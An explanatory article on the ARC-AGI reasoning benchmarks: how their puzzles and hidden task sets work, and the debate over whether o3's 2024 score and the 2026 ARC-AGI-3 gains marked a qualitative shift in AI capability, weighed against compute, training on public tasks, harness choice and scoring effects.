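# What a breakthrough score on a novel reasoning benchmark shows about AI capability, and how benchmark organisers present it

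## Background: tests built from unfamiliar puzzles

A novel reasoning benchmark is a test for artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which each task depends on an unfamiliar rule that the system must work out during the test. Benchmarks in general are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare systems with one another or with people. Most cover a body of knowledge, such as school mathematics, programming or medicine. The designers of a novel reasoning benchmark try to keep learned knowledge out, so their puzzles can look childish, with coloured squares on a grid or shapes that slide or change colour. The best-known example is ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019.

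The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop, builds the tests, keeps their hidden tasks and verifies the results. Since 2024 it has also run yearly contests with prize money for programs whose makers publish their code. Its scores are influential in the industry. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on that year's contest, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all give ARC-AGI results in the documents that accompany their new models.

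Such a test is meant to prevent large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from scoring well through preparation alone. Developers train these models on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. If that text included an exam question or one very like it, the model may answer correctly from something like memory and get the same mark as if it had reasoned. Developers can also train a model on thousands of questions of the type that an exam contains. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes the aim of ARC-AGI as measuring generalisation on novel tasks, "as opposed to skill at tasks that can be prepared for in advance".

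### Having a skill and acquiring one

That aim rests on a distinction Chollet drew in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* between skill at a task and the ability to learn new tasks. A program that beats every human player at Go has skill, but most such programs couldn't pick up a different board game from a few minutes of watching. Chollet argued that AI researchers had been measuring skill and calling it intelligence. Skill is a flawed measure because it depends heavily on what a system already knows and how much it has practised, and a developer can supply both without limit. According to ARC Prize's overview of the tests, *ARC-AGI Series*, developers can "buy" levels of skill for a system, which masks the system's own power to generalise.

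Suppose two people get the same mark in a Portuguese exam, one after ten years in Lisbon and the other after two months with a textbook. They have about the same skill, but most people would call the second the quicker learner. Chollet defines intelligence as this quickness, meaning how efficiently a system turns limited knowledge and experience into a new skill. He also expressed this definition mathematically.

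A test of novel reasoning has to limit what the test-taker needs to know beforehand. ARC-AGI tasks therefore draw only on what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others call core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early. It includes knowing that objects persist and hold together, that small collections can differ in number, and that a shape can be symmetrical or have an inside. The puzzles contain no English, because a language has to be learned. The designers also want tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI systems, because they think such a gap points to something the systems lack other than expertise. These precautions cannot control what a developer has put into a model before it takes the test, and much of the later argument over high scores is about this problem.

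### A task from the first version

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task starts with a few demonstration pairs, typically two to five, each made up of an input grid and the output grid that the task's unstated rule produces from it. The grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. The test-taker then receives a new input grid, or occasionally several, and has to produce the matching output. An answer counts only if every cell is right. People see the grids as coloured squares, while a language model usually gets them as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

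The puzzle below is an invented example, smaller than most real ones. R, B, G and Y stand for red, blue, green and yellow cells, and a dot stands for an empty cell.

```
Pair 1                   Pair 2                   Test

R . . R      R R R R     R . . B      R . . B     . R . R
. . . .  ->  . . . .     . . . .  ->  . . . .     B . . G  ->  ?
. B . .      . B . .     G . G .      G G G .     . . . .
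. . . .      . . . .     . . . .      . . . .     Y . . Y
```

In the first pair, two red cells at the ends of the top row turn into a solid red row, and a lone blue cell stays as it was. Several rules would explain this. Perhaps any row with two coloured cells fills up, or perhaps red spreads sideways. The second pair rules out both ideas, because its top row has a red cell and a blue cell and does not change at all. In the third row of that pair, a green cell appears between two other green cells, and the empty cell to the right of them stays empty. The simplest rule that fits everything is this: where two cells of the same colour share a row, fill the gap between them with that colour. Applied to the test grid, it gives:

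```
. R R R
B . . G
. . . .
Y Y Y Y
```

Yellow does not occur in either demonstration, so a solver that noticed only that red and green make lines would get the bottom row wrong. A solver that filled the whole top row with red would get 15 of the 16 cells right but receive no credit. Because a few examples can be interpreted in more than one way, ARC Prize (2025) allows two attempts at each task.

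The solver does all its learning within a single puzzle, then starts again on the next, which has a different rule. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether systems can reuse the rules they infer, treats the demonstrations as the experience and the inferred rule as the new skill. This is a much narrower sense of "acquiring a skill" than the everyday one.

People manage this without much trouble. Two testers who tried the original hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%. Machines did badly for years. Chollet and colleagues note that between 2020 and early 2024 developers scaled up language models more than ten-thousandfold, while the best score by any method stayed around 34%. That changed in late 2024, and by 2026 the strongest systems had brought ARC-AGI-1 close to saturation, the point at which top scores are too high for a benchmark to distinguish between systems.

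### Longer chains of rules, then games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with the same format and kind of grids, but its tasks require the solver to combine more ideas. Many tasks in the first version could be solved with a single idea, such as "objects fall down". One task in the second version requires the solver to crop the picture to a frame, rescale the coloured objects and fit them into holes of the same shape. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one landed, so the solver has to work through every step. Some rules depend on context, such as one that moves shapes left or right according to the colour of their outline. The invented puzzle above could be changed in a similar way by joining matching cells only in grids with a blue corner. Some tasks also contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to discover, such as small rectangles whose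 holes show which colour belongs to which shape.

These changes made the test much harder for machines. The winning open-source program of the 2024 contest scored 56.0% on the first version's semi-private tasks but 2.5% on the second's, and Chollet and colleagues regard any score below 5% as noise. People also took longer on the second version, though estimates vary. The 2025 paper gives an average of 2.7 minutes per task, while *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives about 5 minutes, compared with about 30 seconds for the first version.

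The foundation tested the new tasks on more than 400 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. On that basis, ARC Prize credits humans with 100% on ARC-AGI-2. Its human panel averaged 60%, so a typical person would score well below the "human" figure listed beside the machines' scores.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, makes a move, and sees what happens. Depending on the game, a move is one of five key presses, an undo, or a click on a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says there are "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The prompt for AI models adds only that they are playing a game and should try to win, so they have to find out what counts as winning.

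ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* features one of these games, a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player does not know which shape they control, that the other shapes are guards, or where the exit is. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Unlike the older tests, which gave the solver all the evidence at the start, this one requires the player to gather it. Each move used to do so counts against the score, which depends on how few moves the player needs compared with people. The foundation again required that at least two of the ten people who tried each game complete every level without having seen the game before. The best AI model at the benchmark's release scored 0.50%.

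### Public, semi-private and private tasks

A puzzle is new to a model only as long as its solution is not in the training data, so ARC Prize groups its tasks by how many outsiders can access them.

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Fully private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks | 100 tasks, added in 2024 | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 1,000 training and 120 evaluation tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
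| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

Anyone can download the public tasks, and developers may train their systems on the training portion, so high scores on public tasks are hard to interpret. ARC Prize pointed out in *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* that many leading language models had learned from data on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and that this data includes solutions to the public evaluation tasks.

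The fully private tasks offer the best protection, and ARC Prize uses them to decide its contests. Entrants submit a program, which runs without internet access on the servers of Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Leading commercial models cannot take part because their owners do not hand them over, and outsiders can reach them only through an application programming interface (API), an online channel for sending requests to the company's computers. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives this as the reason OpenAI's o3 model could not take the fully private test.

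ARC Prize reserves the semi-private set for testing commercial models. Its tasks are unpublished, but each test sends them to the computers of the company whose model is being tested. ARC Prize requires these companies to agree not to retain the data, and acknowledges that a small risk of leakage remains. How well a public score predicts a hidden one depends on the version of the benchmark. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 matched its evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between them. For ARC-AGI-3, they deliberately made the public games easier and gave the hidden games largely different mechanics. The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games.

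### The systems that take the tests

A plain language model starts its answer immediately, producing one piece of text after another. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to produce a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On the invented puzzle, these steps might include guessing that red spreads sideways, checking this against the second pair, rejecting it and trying something else.

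Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Users or testers can increase it by letting the chain of thought run longer or by drawing more samples, which are independent attempts at a task. Samples may differ because models generate text partly by chance, and a developer can combine many of them into one answer, for example by choosing the output grid that appears most often. In the tests behind ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 drew 6 samples per task in one configuration and 1,024 in the other.

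The harness is the software around a model during a test. It determines what the model receives, what carries over from one step to the next, and which tools the model can use, such as a program for running code. Static grid puzzles require few decisions about the harness. A game in ARC-AGI-3 can run to hundreds of moves, with 4,096 cells in every frame, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so how the harness handles memory becomes important. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results under a Standard harness, which carries forward the notes the model saves, and a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

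When ARC-AGI scores have risen suddenly, some observers have concluded that AI systems had gained a new kind of ability, while others have suspected heavy computation, training on similar puzzles or a favourable harness. They disagree mainly about two results, both achieved by OpenAI models on semi-private tasks. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within the public leaderboard's cost limit. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness.

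## The December 2024 o3 result and the argument for a qualitative shift

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, at the end of a twelve-day series of product launches. ARC Prize presented the model's scores at the event alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The public could not yet use the model, but ARC Prize had tested a preview version. It later called this version o3-preview, because the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

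### The two runs

ARC Prize ran o3-preview on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, at two settings that OpenAI chose. The model scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computation. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell understood the final answer to be the most frequent one among the samples.

The token counts show that the larger run used its extra computation to make far more attempts, each about as long as those in the smaller run. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The smaller run used 33.5 million of them and the larger run 5.7 billion, but both averaged roughly 56,000 per attempt.

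The test has only 100 tasks. If they are treated as a random sample of similar puzzles, o3's score of 75.7% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The best earlier score on the same tasks was 53.6%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

Prices for the two runs are much less certain than their sample and token counts, because o3-preview had no retail price. ARC Prize at first gave no figure for the 1,024-sample run, and Mitchell reported $20 per task for the smaller one. In 2025 Chollet and colleagues put the two at $200 and $20,000 per task. ARC Prize's revised estimates of December 2025, based on OpenAI's rate for a later model, o3-pro, are about $27 and $4,560 per task. At $200 per task, the smaller run would have cost $20,000 in total, twice the limit for the public leaderboard on which ARC Prize ranked it first.

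OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 300 of the benchmark's 400 public training tasks, or 75%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes this as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", but the original announcement and Mitchell's count both indicate that the figure refers to the training tasks alone. The rules allow such training. OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize did not test a version without this training, so the December figures cannot show how much it helped.

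### Chollet's argument

Chollet wrote the announcement, in which he called the result "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities" by comparison with earlier language models. He denied that o3 was AGI. Fortune (2024) quoted a post of his from the same day in which he wrote that a "fair number" of simple tasks still defeated it. His reasons for seeing a change in kind can be set out in four steps:

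- o3-preview had not met the tasks before.
- Earlier GPT models scored near zero on such tasks, however large OpenAI made them.
- Size alone therefore cannot explain the new score.
- So o3-preview does something that the earlier models could not: while answering, it recombines what it knows into a new procedure for the task.

The conclusion draws on Chollet's picture of how language models work. He thinks of a model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. A prompt retrieves one of them and the model runs it. This works well when training has supplied a suitable program, but fails when none fits, because the solver then has to build a new one from the pieces. In the invented puzzle from the background section, the rule is to fill the gap between two matching cells in a row. A model might have one routine for finding cells of the same colour and another for drawing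 a line between two points, but never have seen a rule that combines them. On Chollet's account, a model like GPT-4o would tend to fail there, while o3 could put the two routines together.

Chollet suggested that o3 searches for a program written in ordinary language. Each chain of thought is a candidate program, a list of steps for solving the task. The system explores many chains, backing up when one leads nowhere, and presumably a second model judges which are promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games by looking ahead through possible moves, with a neural network to suggest which ones to explore.

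He also saw two weaknesses in the method. A computer can check a Python program by running it on the demonstration pairs, but it cannot check a chain of thought this way, so a wrong judgement by the second model may go uncorrected. The system also depends on examples of reasoning that people wrote and experts labelled, whereas AlphaZero learned its games by itself.

### What ARC Prize observed and what Chollet inferred

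The evidence that the hidden tasks were new to o3-preview is incomplete, so the claim rests partly on trust. ARC Prize had never published the tasks, but during 2024 it had sent them to commercial providers' servers, which Chollet and colleagues listed as a leakage risk in their technical report on that year's contest. They also compare a system's scores on hidden and public tasks, and treat a gap of more than ten points as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the system has adapted too closely to the published examples. With 6 samples, o3-preview passed this check, scoring 82.8% on the public evaluation tasks, seven points above its semi-private score. Still, "new" here means a new rule in a familiar kind of puzzle, since the model had trained on 300 others.

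Earlier GPT models scored low. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* cites scores that Knoop compiled of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020, 2% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In March 2025 ARC Prize reported that GPT-4.5, a newer OpenAI model that answers without a long chain of reasoning, also scored low, at 10.3%.

These figures are for models answering a direct prompt, though, and GPT-4o did much better as part of a larger system. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had it write thousands of short Python programs per task, ran them on the demonstration pairs and kept the ones that worked. His system scored 43% on the semi-private tasks. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came between GPT-4o and o3 and scored 18% with a direct prompt. Chollet himself noted in the announcement that a large ensemble of low-compute contest programs could now reach 81% on the fully private tasks. He called o3's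 adaptability unprecedented only "in the GPT-family models", and the claim holds with that restriction.

The conclusion that "size alone cannot explain it" follows from this record if size means training a bigger model on more data. Chollet went further, writing that "you couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results". That is doubtful if the extra compute is used for answering tasks rather than for training. In the 2024 technical report, he and his colleagues estimated that a system like Greenblatt's could reach 85% by generating and checking about 100 million programs per task, costing millions of dollars. This estimate conflicts with his claim, though nobody has run the experiment.

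Even with size ruled out, recombination is not the only possible explanation for the gain. Unlike GPT-4o answering a direct prompt, o3-preview was trained in long reasoning, pooled at least six samples and was deliberately trained on ARC tasks. Any of these could have contributed. ARC Prize's own figures suggest that reasoning training accounts for a good part of the gain. In a January 2025 analysis, ARC Prize listed o1 at medium effort with a score of 31% and classed its method as "no search".

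Chollet introduced his account of how o3 works with the words "we can only speculate". Mitchell quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the comparison with AlphaZero was misguided. Lambert, also speculating, believed that o3 could be a single language model writing out its reasoning in the usual way, with no separate search procedure. If Lambert is right, Chollet is wrong about the search, but o3 might still recombine knowledge as it writes.

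*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that a high score does not reveal the method that produced it. For example, ten different models exceed 85% on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, but their scores do not show how they reached that level. Chollet nevertheless dropped his caveat by the end of the announcement, where he claimed, based on the score itself, that o3 "fixes the fundamental limitation" of language models and does so through program search.

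However, even with 1,024 samples, o3-preview failed about 9% of the public evaluation tasks, and ARC Prize considered the failed tasks straightforward for people. One only required the solver to draw lines between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that a line crossed. Chollet took such failures as a sign of fundamental differences between o3-preview and human intelligence. They also count against a simple reading of his theory, because a system good at recombination should be able to combine pieces such as lines, crossings and changes of colour.

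### First reactions

Mitchell first responded on the social network Bluesky that solving the tasks "by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose". A day later she withdrew the term "brute-force" and said "heuristic search" was a better description, because brute force would mean trying candidates with little guidance, whereas a trained language model generates each of o3's chains of thought. She still thought that using so much computation went against the spirit of the test.

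Mitchell's main question was whether o3 had used the abstractions that the puzzles are about. She recalled a neural network DeepMind had trained to play the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The network scored very well, but it played dramatically worse after other researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. Apparently it had learned which action goes with which arrangement of pixels and had no concept of a paddle. Mitchell wanted o3 tested on variants of the same tasks and on the same concepts in other settings. She also wanted to know whether it could do as well without its training on ARC tasks.

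In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that outsiders had been able to examine so little. OpenAI had chosen what to show, and apart from ARC Prize's test, no one outside the company had tried the model on a range of problems. He suspected that the model would do well where a developer can generate many similar practice problems in advance, and worse elsewhere. He agreed with Chollet about AGI, writing that passing ARC might be necessary for it but was certainly not sufficient. He also took OpenAI's decision not to call the model GPT-5 as a strong hint that its scope was limited, which is a weak argument because companies choose product names for many reasons.

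In a follow-up, *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Marcus accepted that the test had followed ARC Prize's rules, but he thought many viewers would have assumed that o3 attempted the puzzles without preparation, as a person would. He also complained that graphs from both OpenAI and ARC Prize left out rival results, including one from a group at MIT whose system had scored 47.5% on the semi-private tasks, about halfway between o1 and o3. The missing experiment that mattered most to him was a run of the same model without the ARC training. According to Marcus, Chollet publicly agreed that such a run would have been the best thing to present.

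In announcing the result, Chollet called an open-source replication of o3 "crucial" for understanding its strengths, limits and bottlenecks, and hoped the 2025 contest would help produce one. ARC Prize published the prompt, attempts and results from its high-compute testing, and invited people to look for patterns in the failures. Researchers could use this material to see which puzzles o3 got wrong, but they would have needed access to the system or a faithful copy of it to determine how it worked.

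In January 2025, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* asked whether o3's score was evidence of intelligence or showed the limits of ARC-AGI as a measure of it. Neither the critics nor Chollet could yet answer that question.

### The released model, April 2025

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it differed from the model ARC Prize had tested. The released model could take in images, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less test-time compute. OpenAI said it had not trained this model directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize tested it that month at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The table compares the results with those of o3-preview. All scores are on semi-private tasks, and an asterisk marks an estimate that ARC Prize made in March 2025 from ARC-AGI-1 tasks it had carried over into the new test.

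| Model and setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 4%* |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 15–20%* |
| o3, low effort | 41% | 1.9% |
| o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% |
| o3, high effort (first full result, June 2025) | 60.8% | 6.5% |

ARC Prize left the high-effort runs off its leaderboard in April because the model returned no answer for most tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, it answered 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. That would have looked better than o3-preview's result with 6 samples, but the 37 were not a fair sample, because tasks that finished early had higher accuracy and the missing ones tended to be those that models also failed at lower settings. Counting every missing answer as wrong would have made the score too low, at about 30%, which is below the low setting's score. Two months later, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI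 reasoning system. There is no clear winner* reported a full score of 60.8%. It also reported that the foundation's testing software had repeatedly timed out on long reasoning runs.

These results partly address the concern about training on ARC tasks. The released o3 was not trained directly on them, yet at medium effort it scored about five times as high as GPT-4.5. ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely, because the public tasks are so widely available. We don't know how much the training added to o3-preview's score, because the two versions of o3 differed in training data, computation and underlying model, and nobody has varied one of these while holding the others fixed.

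ARC Prize's results strengthened Chollet's claim that size alone cannot explain the gains. Typical systems using a single chain of thought levelled off at about 30% on ARC-AGI-1, and o3 at medium effort scored well above that. The high-effort result cost only about $0.50 per task, so a score of around 60% did not require hundreds of samples.

ARC-AGI-2 was a harder test of o3's claimed ability to adapt to unfamiliar tasks. At low and medium effort, o3 scored under 3%, which is within the noise. When ARC Prize introduced the benchmark, it reported that reasoning systems could consistently solve tasks with one or very few rules, but struggled when several rules interacted or when the right rule depended on context. If o3 was recombining what it knew, it could manage only fairly simple combinations. This limit did not last in later models. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a July 2026 newsletter article by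 Alberto, reports that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both versions of the benchmark.

In December, Chollet forecast that ARC-AGI-2 might reduce o3's score to "under 30%" even at high compute. The April scores were far lower, but they only weakly support the forecast because it was about o3-preview running with much more compute than the released model had. The 15–20% in the table is a closer comparison, but it is an estimate. Chollet also expected a smart person to score above 95% without training, but the average in ARC Prize's human panel was 60%.

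The retest did not clarify how o3 works. In April, ARC Prize suggested that o3 might process problems in an enhanced way or use more advanced sampling methods, but wrote that without details of its architecture "this remains speculative". In June it added that the laboratories do not disclose which techniques they use to recombine knowledge. It did report that OpenAI had told the testers to set o3-preview's number of samples separately from its level of reasoning effort.

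## What would count as a qualitative shift

Chollet called o3's result a "qualitative shift", and in September 2026 ARC Prize described GPT-6 Astra as "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". Such phrases can mean at least four things, which require different evidence.

The most modest claim of a qualitative shift is that one score rose a lot. To show this, a tester has to run the old and new systems under the same conditions and find a gain larger than the margin of error.

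A stronger claim is that the pace of progress has changed. A single benchmark can't establish that. Establishing it requires scores from many tests over several years, so that new scores can be compared with the earlier trend.

A qualitative shift might also mean that the system works differently inside, as Chollet meant when he wrote that o3 searches for programs. A researcher could test such a claim by finding the suspected mechanism and disabling it to see whether the ability disappears. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic did roughly this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They studied small components of language models that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. These components formed during a short stretch of training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text. When the researchers disabled them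 in small models, the models lost much of that ability.

Finally, the phrase can mean that a system succeeds on a class of tasks that no system could do before. For this to be true, earlier systems must fail even with many attempts and good software around them, and the new one must succeed on more than the easiest cases. A score of zero on a small test isn't enough to show that earlier systems can't do the tasks, because a model that fails all 100 tasks on a test could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%.

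### How a gradual gain can look sudden

A large rise in a score may come from a small improvement in the underlying skill. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and errors are independent. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
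| All ten steps right | 0.1% | 2.8% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 50% to 70% adds less than three percentage points to the final score, while raising it from 80% to 95% adds almost fifty. Someone who saw only the final scores might think the model had not improved for years and then had a breakthrough.

The calculation shows only that the shape of a curve depends on what the tester counts. It doesn't show that the gain from 80% to 95% is small, since that gain cuts the errors from one step in five to one in twenty, which may be hard to do.

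### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers were arguing about this problem before o3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, published in 2022 by Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one example, arithmetic with small numbers, the smaller GPT-3 models scored near zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They acknowledged that giving credit only for exact answers might hide gradual improvement, but noted that sudden gains also occurred on many classification tasks, where the model only has to pick a label.

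In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo scored the same arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models in two ways. The share of exactly right answers rose suddenly with model size, but the improvement was steady when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. They also tested the smaller models on many more problems and found above-chance accuracy that had been too low for a smaller test to detect. In BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both of which treat an answer as either right or wrong.

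Wei replied in a blog post that people want the exact answer in arithmetic, and that a sum with most of its digits right is still wrong. This is a good defence of the metric, but it doesn't address Schaeffer's main point, which was about whether the gains are sudden and unpredictable. A model that finishes 60% of ten-step jobs is useful in ways that one finishing 11% is not, even if the improvement was gradual.

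Later work suggests that the choice of metric explains many of the jumps, though probably not all. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du, Aohan Zeng and colleagues plotted test scores against how well models predicted text during training. On some tasks, including school mathematics, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the models' predictions reached a certain quality, then started to climb. The threshold remained with smoother metrics, such as the probability a model gave to the right answer.

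A new mechanism can also develop gradually even when the score jumps suddenly. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to do addition on a clock face with 113 hours. The network first memorised its training examples, and much later its accuracy on new sums shot up. The researchers worked out the method it had learned, traced it back through training, and found that it had been forming well before the jump.

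### All-or-nothing marking in ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the kind of marking that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised, in which one wrong cell fails the whole task. If errors were independent, raising accuracy per cell from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance of getting a 10 by 10 grid fully right from 37% to 90%. Real errors are not independent, because a solver with the wrong rule usually gets many cells wrong. The number of reasoning steps is therefore a better guide to how errors compound than the number of cells. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two steps. With two steps, raising accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises the score from 64% to 90%, so compounding alone would not explain a rise from 5% to 76%.

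Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every type of system they surveyed, and concluded that all of them had fundamental limitations in combining rules. But longer chains of steps would produce such drops without any special limitation, and may explain much of the difference. If ARC-AGI-2 tasks had five times as many steps and the model were equally accurate at each, its ARC-AGI-2 score would be its ARC-AGI-1 score raised to the fifth power.

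This simple rule fits surprisingly well. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table running to November 2026, has 37 entries with scores on both versions. The rule comes within five points of the actual ARC-AGI-2 score for 28 of them and within ten points for 35. Beam 1.0, a model from the company Reflection, scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1, from which the rule predicts 22% on ARC-AGI-2. Its actual score was 23.5%. For the released o3 at high effort, which is not in that table, the rule predicts 8%, and the model scored 6.5%.

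The factor of five was chosen to fit the scores, and nobody has counted the steps. Many entries are also close to 100% on both tests, where almost any rule would fit. Still, the scores look like those of systems that became steadily more reliable. The leading models now lose only a few points between the two versions, so whatever limited the earlier systems was not fundamental.

ARC-AGI-3 has a different kind of threshold. A player scores nothing in a game until it completes a level, even if it partly understands the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped the paint. It never combined the two findings and scored 0%. In another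 game it misunderstood what clicking did but completed the first level anyway, because the level happened to be forgiving, and then got stuck on the second. The low scores of early 2026 therefore left out some real learning and included some luck.

### The scores between GPT-4o and o3

Chollet compares o3 with four years of GPT models, whose scores rose from 0% to 5%, but this omits most of what happened in 2024. o1-preview scored 18% and o1 scored 31%, both between GPT-4o's 5% and o3-preview's 75.7%. Vahdati and colleagues also list two contest entries in that range, at 53.5% and 55.5%.

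Percentages make it hard to compare gains at different points on the scale, because moving from 1% to 5% can be as difficult as moving from 50% to 80%. Odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are often a fairer measure. The odds rose by a factor of about 4 from GPT-4o to o1-preview, 2 from o1-preview to o1, and 7 from o1 to o3-preview, so the last step was the largest in odds as well as in percentage points.

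However, o3-preview pooled several samples and had trained on ARC tasks. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 is more comparable to o1, and it scored 53% at medium effort. Its odds of solving a task were about 2.5 times o1's, a smaller gain than the one from GPT-4o to o1-preview. If something changed in kind during 2024, the ARC scores point to the first reasoning model in September as much as to o3 in December.

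The fifth-power rule gives another reason for caution. From o3-preview's 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, it predicts about 25% on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize estimated 4%. With 1,024 samples, it predicts 51%, but ARC Prize estimated 15–20%. Compared with later models, o3-preview was much better at ARC-AGI-1 than at ARC-AGI-2, as one would expect if preparation for ARC-AGI-1 had helped it. ARC Prize based both estimates on a limited set of tasks, so they are weak evidence.

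Some gains did appear outside ARC. At the December launch, OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch AI, the research institute that built FrontierMath, later measured about 10% for the released version, still a clear advance over earlier models.

### The ARC-AGI-3 series of 2026

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster, but the most widely repeated comparison exaggerates the latest gain. It compares Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Astra's score comes from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard one. The Next Web had previously published the comparison without that caveat. The table below lists each new record, using only Standard-harness scores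 on semi-private games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at release | about 0.5% | – | – |
| Before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, max effort | 7.78% | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, high effort | 30.16% | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, max effort | 62.7% | 32.5 | 3.9 |

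Two other models tested in the spring, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, so scores barely moved for some time. Scores from before Opus 4.8 are not directly comparable with later ones. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had changed its standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward from one move to the next. It did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost, so part of the rise from 0.5% to 1.5% may come from the prompt. The effort settings differ too. Opus 5 was tested only once, at high effort, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes to a short testing window. Astra scored 54.8% at a setting also called high.

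Astra's gain is the largest in the table when measured in points, but smaller than the previous two when measured in odds. By odds, the strongest candidate for a break in the trend is either GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. The record had already risen twentyfold between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so it does not fit a step function, which is flat before and after a single jump. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, used the milder phrase "meaningful step change".

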